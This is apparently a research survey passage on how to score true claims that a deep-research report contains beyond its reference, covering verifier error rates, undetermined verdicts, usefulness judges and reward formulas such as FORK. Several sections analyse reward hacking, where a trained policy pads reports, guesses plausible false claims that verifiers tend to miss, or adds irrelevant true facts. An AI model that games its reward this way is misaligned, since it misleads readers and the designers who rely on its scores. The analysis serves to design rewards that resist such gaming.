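SAFE and DeepFact-Eval accept a similar share of unsupported claims, but SAFE also rejects most supported ones. GPTResearcher accepts nearly everything. Checking ten claims together cuts the cost of DeepFact-Eval by more than 80% but almost doubles the share of unsupported claims it accepts. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, but it is not minor for a scorer that gives credit for extra claims. Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 raises accuracy to 87.2%, though by the same calculation about 19% of unsupported claims are still accepted. Newer models may do better, but a designer should measure the shares of supported and unsupported claims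 that the model in use accepts.

There are two reasons for caution about DeepFact-Eval's lead. First, with only 15 reports, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over GPTResearcher runs from 7.4 to 23.3 points. Second, the experts who labelled the claims revised their labels when DeepFact-Eval's arguments convinced them. The revisions may have been right, but this procedure could bias the benchmark in DeepFact-Eval's favour. The 120 planted errors among the 621 claims don't have this problem, because their answers are known.

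Cost may decide which check is possible in training. Suppose the policy writes 16 reports on each question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, and each report has 40 extra claims. Checking all 640 claims would cost about $742 per question with DeepFact-Eval, $134 if DeepFact-Eval checks them in groups of ten, and $0.61 at DEER's price for checking cited pages. A designer could run the source check on every claim and the literature check on a random sample of those that pass. The sample would at least provide an estimate of how many accepted claims are outdated or disputed.

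### How well unassisted experts do

Designers usually rely on experts to judge how good a verifier is. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable experts are when they work without an agent's help. The participants were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health, and each had at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Each student proposed six research questions in their own specialty, had deep research agents write reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers then sampled 40 claims from each report, favoring claims that were important or likely to be wrong.

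Hidden tests made up 25% of the items. These were claims with known answers, with one supported claim for every four unsupported. The researchers created the unsupported claims by introducing errors into real sentences from the reports. One change swapped the findings of two cited papers. Another changed the rate of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The supported claims were narrow statements with explicit citations, which a model and then a person had checked against the source. Participants knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

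They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Somebody who marked every claim as unsupported without reading it would have scored 80%, so the specialists plainly let many errors through. But the mix of claims limits what else we can conclude. If a is the share of supported claims they accepted and r is the share of unsupported claims they rejected, then

0.2a + 0.8r = 0.608

The experts accepted between 24% and 49% of the unsupported claims. The lower figure holds if they accepted none of the supported claims, and the higher if they accepted all of them. The equation allows any value of a from 0 to 1, so the result is strong evidence that experts miss planted errors but almost no evidence about how often they accept true claims. Crediting extra findings requires knowing both rates.

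Even a separate figure for the supported claims would be imprecise. The test set that Huang and colleagues compiled has 143 hidden claims, but only 23 are supported and the other 120 are planted errors. If experts accepted 18 of the 23, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 58% to 90%. The supported claims were also easier to confirm than an extra finding that combines several papers, because each had a narrow scope and a citation that pointed directly to the evidence.

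Designers can avoid these problems when testing a verifier, whether a person or a model, by using equal numbers of true and false claims and reporting the acceptance rate for each. With 100 of each, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for a rate of 90% and about 8 for a rate of 20%. The true claims should include correct findings that the reference lacks, since the verifier will have to judge these. The experts in this study did become more accurate when they compared an agent's evidence with their own, under a protocol called Audit-then-Score, so a person and a model together may be a better standard than either alone.

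### What verifier errors do to the score

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which is close to the estimated rates for DeepFact-Eval. How many errors receive credit depends on the claims that the policy sends it:

| | 80 true, 20 false | 40 true, 60 false | 80 true, 120 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims credited | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| False claims credited | 4 | 12 | 24 |
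| Total credited | 76 | 48 | 96 |
| False share of the credited claims | 5% | 25% | 25% |

In general, if t is the share of the extra claims that are true, and the verifier accepts a share a of true claims and b of false ones, then

false share = b(1 − t) / (at + b(1 − t))

A designer who tests the verifier on reports written before training might find that 5% of its credit goes to false claims, as in the left-hand column, and conclude that it is good enough. Once the policy writes more false claims, that share rises to 25%, even though the verifier's two acceptance rates are unchanged.

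Training can push the policy in this direction when the reward formula doesn't fix the number of claims, and few formulas do. The first two columns both have 100 extra claims, and the worse mix gets less credit, 48 instead of 76, so training wouldn't favour it if the number were fixed at 100. In the right-hand column, the policy has kept its 80 true claims and added 100 false ones, which raises its credit from 76 to 96. If one report in a GRPO group adds false claims like this and the others don't, training will favour it.

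A policy with a limited number of steps can earn more credit by guessing than by searching. Finding a new true claim may take ten searches and earns an expected credit of 0.9, while five plausible guesses take no searches and earn an expected 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. Searching less and guessing more leads to fewer true claims and more false ones. A penalty for rejected claims would weaken this incentive.

The verifier's 20% acceptance rate for false claims will not stay constant during training. A false claim raises the reward only if the verifier accepts it, so training favours the kinds of error that the verifier tends to miss. These might include second-hand citations, or precise figures on subjects where few pages could contradict them. If the rate rose to 50%, the mix of 40 true and 60 false claims would earn credit for 36 true and 30 false ones, and 45% of the credited claims would be false.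 The verifier therefore needs testing throughout training, on claims from the current policy.

Reducing the acceptance of false claims is usually more effective than increasing the acceptance of true ones. With 40 true and 60 false claims, if a verifier accepted all the true claims and 20% of the false ones, 23% of the claims it accepted would be false. If it accepted 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, that share would be 14%. Requiring agreement between two verifiers that each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones would reduce it to 7% if their errors were independent, but they would accept only 81% of true claims. In practice, two models that use the same search engine will read many of the same pages and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

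But accepting few claims doesn't necessarily make a verifier accurate. At the rates in the comparison above, SAFE would credit about 32 of 80 true claims and 4 of 20 false ones. It would discard more than half of the extra findings, and about 10% of the claims it credited would still be false. That is twice the share for the verifier that accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

### When a verifier cannot determine the answer

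Checkers sometimes can't judge a claim true or false, most simply because the source won't open. The people who checked claims for Han and colleagues used a separate label, "Error", when a broken link, a paywall or a CAPTCHA kept them from reading the source. Such a failure isn't evidence for or against the claim, because the same page might open for another reader or on the next day.

Such cases can be common. Of 100 claims that people checked for DEER, 82 were supported and 5 were not. The remaining 13 presumably received the label "Error", the only other one available. If so, leaving them out gives a supported share of 82/87, or 94%, while counting them as failures gives 82%. DEER's formula for factuality divides supported claims by all claims that need outside evidence, with no stated exception for pages that didn't load. Using this formula as a reward would teach a policy to avoid websites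 that block automated readers, including many academic journals, even if they are accurate.

More often the page loads but the evidence is insufficient. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Unknown statements outnumbered Wrong ones for all nine systems. Their measure of accuracy is the number of Right statements divided by the number of all statements, so Unknown lowers it exactly as much as Wrong does:

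| Average per report | Perplexity | Gemini | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36.16 | 66.65 | 47.65 |
| Wrong | 9.08 | 4.16 | 2.23 |
| Unknown | 16.10 | 16.18 | 8.02 |
| Right as a share of all statements | 58.9% | 76.6% | 82.3% |
| Right as a share of Right and Wrong | 79.9% | 94.1% | 95.5% |

Manus leads Gemini by 5.7 percentage points when Unknown statements count against a system and by 1.4 when they don't. Wang and colleagues interpret these statements mainly as weakly grounded claims. Some surely are, but others may be true claims that the agent couldn't confirm. Their comparison with experts can't distinguish the two, because they combined Wrong and Unknown into one negative category.

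The newest and most original findings are especially likely to be judged "cannot be determined". A result published last week may appear in only one paper, with no reviews or independent confirmation, and search engines may not have indexed that paper yet. An original finding may not appear in any source. If an agent combines figures from two reports to calculate a growth rate that nobody has published, a search for that rate will find nothing. Well-known facts appear on hundreds of pages, but they are also more likely to be in the reference already. A scorer that treats "cannot be determined" as "false" therefore probably penalizes extra findings more than any other kind of true claim, though this is inferred from how verifiers work rather than measured directly.

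The definition of "supported" affects how serious the problem is. Huang and colleagues require one source that supports the claim and no equally credible source that contradicts it, so a new result supported by a single solid paper can pass. A rule that requires two independent sources would exclude it. They also judge whole sentences, and one inconclusive part makes the whole sentence inconclusive unless another part is contradicted. If a sentence contains four claims and a verifier has an independent 0.9 probability of confirming each, it can confirm the whole sentence only 66% of the time. Splitting sentences into claims before checking them avoids much of this loss.

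A verifier should therefore record why it reached no verdict, because different causes need different responses:

| Why there is no verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The page doesn't load | Try again later or look for another copy |
| The evidence covers only part of the claim | Split the claim and check the parts |
| No source states the claim, but it follows from others | Check the premises, then the calculation or inference |
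| Credible sources disagree | Record the disagreement and ask a specialist |
| The search finds nothing relevant | Leave the claim undetermined and search again later |

Some claims will still remain undetermined. When Huang and colleagues asked experts to settle 17 disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and SciFact, the experts were not confident enough to decide 7 of them. A verifier that only reads published work also cannot test a claim which that work does not address. Settling such a claim might take a new experiment or simulation, which none of these systems can run.

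## Judging whether a true extra claim is useful

A verifier can confirm that *Avatar* takes place on a moon called Pandora, but that fact doesn't help a reporter who wants to know when the film held the box office record. If every true extra claim earns credit, a system can raise its score by adding irrelevant facts like this one, which are easy to find and confirm.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for factual precision and level of detail began adding general statements during training that were true but had little to do with the question. Its answers won 36.9% of comparisons with the base model's. A version also rewarded for relevance won 54.4%, and its precision still rose by 23.1 percentage points. Putting more weight on detail lowered the win rate to 45.7%, even with the relevance reward.

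*Core* (2024) reports that scorers that split a text into claims and verify each one often give high marks to obvious or repetitive text. It addresses this by selecting the informative claims before scoring.

### Relevance, redundancy and importance

A true claim can be useless because it has nothing to do with the question, because the report already contains it, or because it is too minor to matter. If a judge gives one overall rating for usefulness, nobody can tell afterwards why it rejected a claim. Separate questions avoid this:

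| Test | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Which part of the question does the claim help to answer? If none, reject it. |
| Redundancy | Does the rest of the report already state the claim or clearly imply it? If so, reject it. |
| Importance | If someone deleted the claim, would the answer, the reader's confidence in it or the reader's decision change? If not, reject it. |

A question from *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks set in companies, shows how the tests work. It asks how Lee's Market, a fictional supermarket chain, can use FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food, to improve food safety and customer trust. Suppose a report already says that the chain tracks 250 high-risk products, which make up 30% of its inventory. Here are four invented extra claims:

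| Extra claim | Relevant? | New to the report? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover was 18% last year | No | | |
| 70% of the inventory is not high-risk | Yes | No, it follows from the 30% | |
| The act behind the rule became law in 2011 | Yes, as background | Yes | No |
| Two suppliers cannot provide the records that the rule requires | Yes | Yes | Yes, the chain must deal with them first |

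A judge should check relevance first because an irrelevant claim needs no further assessment. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) uses this order in a prompt for rating research questions. The judge first decides whether a question is on topic, and an off-topic question automatically gets zero for originality and the other qualities.

A scorer should check for redundancy before judging importance because the deletion test goes wrong on repeated claims. If a report mentions the supplier problem twice, deleting either mention changes nothing, so a judge would reject both. The scorer should merge such claims and test them once. When several studies support the same conclusion, the judge should also consider them as a group, because each may seem dispensable on its own even though deleting all of them would leave the conclusion without support. A second independent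 study gives the reader more reason to trust the result, so it should not be treated as a repetition of the first.

The judge also needs to know who will read the report and why. Exact record-keeping requirements may matter a lot to the chain's compliance manager but little to someone planning an advertising campaign. DRBench gives each task a persona, such as a regulatory affairs manager. A designer can do the same, and should write down the reader and the decision they face before any reports arrive, so that no report influences the standard.

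A judge can rate a claim's usefulness without checking whether the claim is true. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which studies scientific claims drawn from datasets, tells its judge to assume that a claim is correct and rate only what it adds to a first-pass analysis of the data. A separate prompt assesses the evidence. This prevents the judge from rating a claim as valuable just because it is well supported, or as worthless because it is hard to confirm.

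Separating the questions can also save money, because a usefulness test needs only the question and the report and so costs much less than a literature check. If 60% of the extra claims failed the usefulness tests, the cost of checking a group of 16 reports with DeepFact-Eval would fall from $742 to about $297. The scorer should still check a sample of the rejected claims, because a false statement can mislead a reader even if it is irrelevant to the question.

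### DRBench's limit on the number of claims

DRBench uses a limit to control padding and does not judge usefulness. In its 100 tasks, an agent must combine information from the web with findings that the benchmark's makers placed in a fictional company's emails, chats and documents. In early experiments without the limit, several agents reached nearly 100% recall by extracting whole documents.

The judge therefore reads only the first k claims, where k is the number of findings in the reference plus five. The extra five leave an agent room for a few reasonable additions, since the reference may not contain every relevant finding. *DRBench* gives no further justification for choosing five, and concedes that the cutoff may seem arbitrary and that it limits the benchmark's ability to reward new discoveries.

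Suppose that the reference has 10 findings, and a report contains all of them along with 8 extra findings. The judge reads 15 of the 18 claims, so the score depends on their order:

| Order of claims | Reference findings read | Extra findings read | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference findings first | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Random order, on average | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.83 |
| Extra findings first | 7 | 8 | 0.70 |

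The extra findings earn nothing in any of these cases, and they can lower the report's score by up to 0.30. Eight irrelevant facts would have the same effect, because the rule only counts claims. The rule also penalizes the most complete reports the most. If the report had only 7 of the 10 reference findings, all 15 of its claims would fit within the limit and their order wouldn't matter.

The cutoff is even harsher when the reference is short. Some DRBench tasks list only one finding, so the judge reads only the first six claims. A report that puts its eight extra findings first then scores 0, while one that starts with the expected finding scores 1. An agent trained on this score would learn to start with its most predictable result, even though it might reasonably start with its most surprising one.

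A limit on the number of claims also doesn't limit length. DRBench allows a single claim to run over several sentences, so an agent could fit in more material by writing longer claims. If a designer has a reasonably good usefulness judge, it would be better to count only rejected claims towards the limit. A report could then include any number of useful extra findings but only a few irrelevant or repeated statements.

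DRBench also plants irrelevant statements, called distractors, and measures how many of them a report avoids. This gives some information about relevance without requiring anyone to judge the unmatched claims. With GPT-5, DRBench's own agent avoided 93.2% of the distractors but found only 36.5% of the reference findings. However, the distractors are fairly easy to reject because DRBench generates them by prompting for facts from unrelated business areas, such as staffing or facility costs. Much of the padding in real reports is closer to the subject.

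### Weighting claims by importance

Most factuality scores give every claim the same weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a problem. A long answer about the solar system can state that there are nine planets and still score well, because its many other claims are correct.

They give GPT-4o the question and all the claims from a response, and have it rank the claims by importance for answering the question and label each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". They instruct it to ignore correctness, so the claim "nine planets" counts as vital even though it is wrong. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that trusted sources support.

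To test this, Wanner and colleagues collected 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one. It then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information wrong. The versions with a wrong key fact gave these results:

| Type of question | Claims counted | Precision of the original | Precision with a key error |
|---|---|---|---|
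| Single answer | All | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Single answer | Vital only | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | All | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 82.7% | 75.4% |

For questions with a single answer, counting only the vital claims makes the error much more visible: the score falls by 24 percentage points instead of 6. For open-ended questions, it falls by only 7 points instead of 5. A stricter measure flags any response with at least one unsupported vital claim. For single-answer questions, it flagged 89.5% of the altered responses but also 45.0% of the originals. For open-ended questions, it flagged 73.8% of the altered responses and 52.7% of the originals.

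Research reports are closer to the open-ended questions, where the method works less well. GPT-4o labelled 39% of the claims in open-ended answers as vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography. A research question tied to a specific decision may be easier, but their experiments don't include such questions.

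The label a claim gets also seems to depend on which other claims are in the list. In one of their examples, the question asks who wrote a Whitney Houston song. GPT-4o labelled the claim that the song came out in 1987 as less important when the answer named the songwriters, but "okay" when their names were removed. Trivial claims may therefore look better in a poor report than in a good one. To avoid this, a scorer could collect the extra claims from all the reports on a question and have the judge label them together.

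Importance weights can apply to a finding that the reference lacks only if they don't come from the reference. Wanner and colleagues assign importance labels for precision from the question and the response, so an extra finding can be labeled vital. Their recall score uses nuggets from a set of source documents, so a finding that isn't in those documents has no weight. Weights attached to items in a reference report have the same limit.

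A designer can partly solve this problem by attaching the weights to parts of the question. If findings about the cost of complying with a rule have high weights in the reference, a new finding about that cost can receive the same weight. But this doesn't work for parts of the question that are missing from the reference, where an extra finding may be most valuable. The importance test should therefore start from the question and the reader's decision.

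The labels also don't specify how much more a vital claim should count than an "okay" one. Wanner and colleagues don't know the answer, but suggest that it depends on users' preferences and perhaps on the type of question. They tried weights that fall steadily with rank, but this assumes that every claim matters strictly more than the one below it, which they consider unrealistic in most cases.

### Comparing what two reports contribute

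Another approach is to compare two reports directly and judge which contributes more. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates the market's size and how sensitive the estimate is to its assumptions, while the other examines groups of consumers and the services they might need. Both answer the question, and neither is the obvious reference for judging the other.

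CompareDR has 40 tasks and 360 reports from nine systems. Language models proposed criteria for each task, and people revised and completed them before any evaluation began. Of the 1,099 criteria, 776 apply to one report at a time and mostly concern whether it does what the task requires. The other 323 are guidelines for comparing two reports, chiefly on reasoning, synthesis and readability. A comparison of content works as follows:

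1. A model extracts the claims from each report and records how they support one another, with links to the original passages.
2. For each guideline, it finds the relevant passages in both reports and describes up to three substantive differences.
3. If a claim could affect the judgement, a verifier checks the cited source and, if necessary, searches further.
4. The judge decides which report is better on that guideline and by how much. It does this twice, with the reports in opposite orders.

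In RACE, the main score of DeepResearch Bench, the judge also sees two reports but scores each separately. CompareDR's judge has to examine the differences between the reports, so an extra finding is more likely to get attention. However, the prompt requires every difference to cite passages from both reports, which could be a problem when only one of them discusses the subject. The final judge can consult the full reports, which may make up for this.

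The evaluator agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25%. This is a good result, but it provides little support for the more elaborate parts of the method. A judge that only read both reports in full agreed on 83.75%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points. Removing the verifier's findings from the scoring left agreement unchanged. The evaluator failed to recognize any of the seven pairs that people considered equal.

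Wu and colleagues then tested whether their method detects changes in quality. They produced three revisions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one equally good, and people confirmed the direction of every change. The analysis covers 119 of the 120 revisions because one lacks a score from a competing method. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories, was 64.2% for the full method and 37.8% for pointwise scoring, in which the judge applied the same criteria to one report at a time. The full method detected 32 of the 40 improvements, and pointwise scoring detected 6. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because each method's threshold for calling two versions equal was set by maximizing macro-F1 on these same revisions.

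We can learn little about extra findings from these results, because the revisions were not designed to add any. The editing plans changed the analysis, qualifications, synthesis and presentation "while retaining factual material and topic coverage", though some edits may have drawn a new conclusion from facts already in the report. The full method's largest advantage over pointwise scoring was in readability, where it judged 84% of cases correctly, compared with 24% for pointwise scoring. For the quality of evidence, pointwise scoring did slightly better, judging 9 of 18 cases correctly, compared with 8 for the full method.

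A more direct test would start with reports that contain an extra finding that specialists consider true and useful. The designer would copy each report and, in the copy, replace the finding with a true but unimportant statement of the same length. A judge that recognizes useful findings should prefer the original. If the lengths differed, the judge might prefer one report just because it was longer.

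Direct comparison also takes a lot of compute. The evaluation of 360 reports used at least 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. Comparing every pair in a training group of 16 reports would take 120 comparisons for each guideline, or 240 if each pair is compared in both orders. Wu and colleagues found that comparing a new system with two existing systems instead of six reduced token use by 64% and changed its total score by only 0.32 points on average. A training system could use a similar shortcut, though small errors matter more when the reports in a group are close in quality.

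### Usefulness as a matter of opinion

DRBench ignores unmatched claims because judging their usefulness is "inherently subjective and difficult to automate". This is a reasonable objection to the tests for relevance, redundancy and importance. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a finding would change a decision, so a score based on such judgements may seem less objective than recall against a fixed list.

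But somebody also had to decide what belongs on the list. For DRBench, language models proposed company-specific facts that would help to answer each question, with a short justification for each, and annotators reviewed and refined them. That is a judgement of usefulness, made before the agents wrote their reports. A score that ignores all other claims still depends on this judgement, because it gives a value of zero to every finding that the models and annotators didn't include.

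A fixed list has the advantage of applying the same opinion to every report, while new judgements can vary from one judge to another. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether 415 proposed experiments differed from existing work. Claude labelled 387 of them distinct and GPT labelled 298. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27. These figures imply that they gave the same label to about 77% of the experiments, when chance alone would produce 69%. DRBench reports a higher kappa, 0.68, between people and its judge on whether a claim appears in the reference. *rTaste* tested novelty rather than usefulness, but designers should still expect usefulness judgements to be less consistent than matching.

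More specific questions may help. *rTaste* also asks reviewers how many of ten researchers would put an idea on their list of follow-up experiments. A scorer for reports could ask how many of ten people with the same question would want to know a given finding. Judges can still disagree about the number, but they are estimating the same thing, so their answers can be combined into a graded score. Wanner and colleagues cite earlier work by Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman that graded nuggets by combining the ratings of several assessors.

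A designer can test the judge by mixing the reference's findings with the extra claims and some known distractors, without labeling them. If the judge accepts 45 of 50 reference findings and 5 of 50 distractors, an extra claim it accepts has passed a test that most reference findings pass and most distractors fail. If the judge rejects many reference findings, it may be too strict, or the reference may contain findings that few readers need. A specialist can review the rejected findings to determine which.

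## Counting extra claims in the score

After a scorer has found the extra claims in a report, checked them and judged which are useful, it still has to turn the results into a number. A poor rule for doing this can undo the earlier work. Reports A and B, scored against a reference of 10 findings, show how much the rule matters. A has 8 matched claims. B has 6 matched claims, 5 extra findings and 1 false claim.

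### Four scores for the same two reports

The first row below repeats the earlier result. The other rows show the results if the scorer correctly identifies the five extra findings and the false claim.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with reference precision | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| F1 with verified precision | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Recall, plus half a point per extra finding, up to two points | 0.80 | 0.80 |
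| F1 after adding the five extra findings to the reference | 0.70 | 0.81 |

B's verified precision is 11/12, or 0.92, but its recall is still 6/10, so F1 only rises to 0.73. A report containing only B's six matched claims would score 0.75, with or without the five extra findings. Using verified precision therefore removes the penalty for an extra finding but gives no credit for it. The extra findings do raise B's F1 slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73, but only by reducing the weight of its one error, and five true but useless claims would have the same effect. This rule makes sense only if the reference contains everything worth finding.

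The third rule adds points directly:

score = (matched claims + min(0.5 × extra findings, 2)) / 10

B's five extra findings are worth 2.5 points, but the cap reduces this to 2, so B ties with A at 8/10. Under this rule, two extra findings count as much as one finding from the reference, and a fifth adds nothing. Without the cap, B would score 8.5/10 and beat A. With it, any bonus of at least 0.4 points per finding would produce the same tie. The rule also has no precision term, so B's false claim doesn't lower its score.

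Adding the findings to the reference gives it 15 items, so B's recall becomes 11/15 and A's becomes 8/15. This gives each new item the same value as an original one and assumes that A should have found it too. A's score falls from 0.89 to 0.70 although A itself is unchanged, so scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable. The scores also depend heavily on who decides what enters the reference.

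### A precision reward that treats extra findings as padding

Without a precision term, padding can become severe. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on RubricHub-Medical, a set of health questions with rubrics written by language models. Under the standard reward, which was the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a response met, responses became almost four times as long. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started another answer, several times over.

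Telling the judge to check for padding didn't solve the problem. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that each part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. When GPT-5.4 compared responses without seeing the rubric, it preferred the model trained with these rubrics to the original in only 4.3% of cases.

Their own reward, FORK, measures precision sentence by sentence. A grading model splits the response into units of about one sentence and decides which criteria each unit helps to meet. Every criterion has one point of credit, and the units that address it share this point equally. The total credit of unit i is

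cᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼᵢ / Kⱼ

where mⱼᵢ is 1 if unit i contributes to criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and Kⱼ is the number of units that contribute to criterion j. The sum leaves out any criterion that no unit addresses. The grading model then sets a threshold τ, which is always above zero, for the response. A unit counts as necessary (Nᵢ = 1) if its credit is at least τ. Separately, the grading model decides whether the unit is factually correct (Cᵢ = 1), and the method as described involves no search for outside evidence. For a response with n units,

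precision = Σ NᵢCᵢ / n

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Recall is the same as the standard reward. The second formula is the F-beta score, which equals F1 when β = 1 and gives more weight to recall as β increases.

An extra finding addresses no criterion, so its credit is 0, which is below the threshold. Nᵢ is therefore 0, and so is the product NᵢCᵢ, whether or not the finding is true. **A correct sentence outside the rubric lowers precision as much as a fabricated one.** If the criteria are the reference's 10 findings, equally weighted, and each claim in B is one unit, B's reward is 0.55, the same as with reference precision. Deleting the five extra findings would raise it to 0.71, so training would teach the policy to leave them out.

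Sharing credit can also penalize well-supported findings. If four sentences describe four studies that support the same conclusion, each receives 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, none would count as necessary, although the response needs at least one. The grading model can use a lower threshold, but this would let through more repetition elsewhere in the response.

On RubricHub-Medical, Ryu and colleagues report these results, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator:

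| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against the original model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Coverage of the rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| F1, with a model judging necessity directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The lengths are presumably in characters, since the training setup had a limit of 2,000 tokens. FORK's recall is about 3 points lower, but its responses are much shorter and more popular. With β = 1.25, recall returns to 35.8% and precision is still 49.0%. The harmonic mean also matters. When Ryu and colleagues averaged precision and recall instead, recall fell to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for it.

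This is strong evidence against using coverage alone as a reward, but it provides little evidence about extra findings. The precision in the table depends on the rubric, so it can't show whether the sentences that FORK removed were useless. The test of the necessity labels has the same limit. Ryu and colleagues deleted the units that FORK labeled unnecessary from 40 responses and found that recall hardly fell until 40% of all units were gone. Recall against a rubric can't fall when an extra finding is deleted, so this test can't detect the loss.

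The win rate is more informative because its judge doesn't see the rubric. But most of the improvement seems to come from removing repetition. On a scale from 1 to 7, conciseness was 1.14 with the coverage reward and 4.49 with FORK. Factual correctness rose from 3.77 to 4.81, close to the original model's 4.90. FORK's advantage over judging necessity directly also depends on the judge's prompt. With a different prompt, FORK won 84.8% of comparisons against the original model and the simpler version won 84.6%.

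FORK ties necessity to the rubric because the grading model was not good at judging it directly. Ryu and colleagues compared the grading model's judgements on 40 responses with the majority view of three frontier models, and found a correlation of 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. Using the rubric makes the judgement more reliable by narrowing the question, but it also excludes every extra finding. A designer could instead count a unit with no credit as necessary if it passes separate tests for relevance, redundancy and importance, but the score would then depend more on the kind of judgement that models make less reliably.

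None of these experiments involves deep research. The model answers short questions without searching, and its longest responses are much shorter than a typical research report. The closest test is ResearchQA, which takes its questions and criteria from survey papers. On it, a model trained on science questions with β = 1.25 won 67.1% of comparisons with the original model and had a recall of 58.9%. The model trained with the coverage reward won 16.1% but had a recall of 64.4%. Padding is probably a problem in long reports too, but long reports can also contain more findings that the rubric lacks, so penalizing everything outside the rubric may do more harm in them than in short answers.

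### Reduced credit with a limit

In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe videos, using a reward that gives partial credit for correct claims that are missing from the reference. They use captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro as references but treat them as incomplete. A second model splits the trained model's caption into claims, checks each one against the video, and matches the supported claims one to one with those in the reference. *Painting with Words* (2025) had already separated matching from checking in a metric for image captions, and Gao and colleagues use that separation in a training reward.

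Let n be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number that are supported and also match the reference, and R the number of claims in the reference. Then

precision = (M + w(S − M)) / n

recall = (M + w × min(S − M, R − M)) / (R + w × min(S − M, R − M))

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall − length penalty

where w, the credit for a supported claim that matches nothing, is 0.5. The calculation runs separately for ten categories of claim, such as actions, objects and lighting, and then takes a weighted average. Actions have the highest weight, 1.8, because captions most often describe them too thinly.

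The cap in the recall formula is R − M, the number of reference claims the caption missed. If reports A and B are treated as captions with a single category, B misses four reference claims, so at most four of its extra findings count. Its recall is (6 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.67, and further true claims can't raise it. Without the cap, a version of B with 100 extra true claims would have a recall of 56/60, or 0.93, despite missing four of the ten reference findings. Gao and colleagues say that their captioner may exploit an uncapped formula by adding correct but redundant details, though they give no figures.

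The length penalty starts when a caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference, and reaches its maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times. B has 12 claims for a reference of 10, so it pays nothing. The rewards are:

| Report | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| B without its false claim | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| B with only its six matched claims | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

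Even with partial credit, the five extra findings lower the reward from 0.88 to 0.74. Precision is an average, and a claim that earns half a point pulls down any average above one half. The gain in recall is too small to make up for this, particularly since recall has a weight of only 0.3. In this example, the five findings would raise the reward only if w were above about 0.9. FORK and reference precision would penalize B more, but all three rewards are higher when the policy leaves the findings out.

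Designers can check for this problem before training by adding one extra finding to a good report and recalculating the score. If the score falls, the formula discourages extra findings, even if it appears to credit them. Adding the bonus as separate points, like the half point per finding in the first comparison, avoids the problem because the bonus isn't part of an average.

Gao and colleagues tested several versions of the reward, always starting from the same fine-tuned model. DREAM-1K compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description. VCapsBench has a model answer questions about a video from the caption alone.

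| Training reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench accuracy | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 77.5 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 65.2 | 77.3 |
| Verified precision and plain recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 78.0 |
| Reduced credit, precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 66.0 | 77.8 |
| Reduced credit, recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 78.5 |
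| Reduced credit, both | 48.2 | 36.3 | 67.8 | 78.6 |

The third row gives supported extra claims full credit in precision and none in recall, like the second rule for A and B. The final row beats it on all four measures, but this doesn't show that half credit works better than full credit, because other things changed too. The final version also gives credit in recall, and its description includes a length penalty that is absent from the third row's description. Gao and colleagues didn't vary w systematically, and every row comes from a single training run.

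DREAM-1K's precision may also favour captions that stay close to its own reference descriptions. VCapsBench is a fairer test of extra details because people verified its questions against the videos. The gains there are smaller, at 2.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in coverage. The results suggest that a reward can give unmatched claims some credit without making the captions worse, but they don't show that 0.5 is the right amount.

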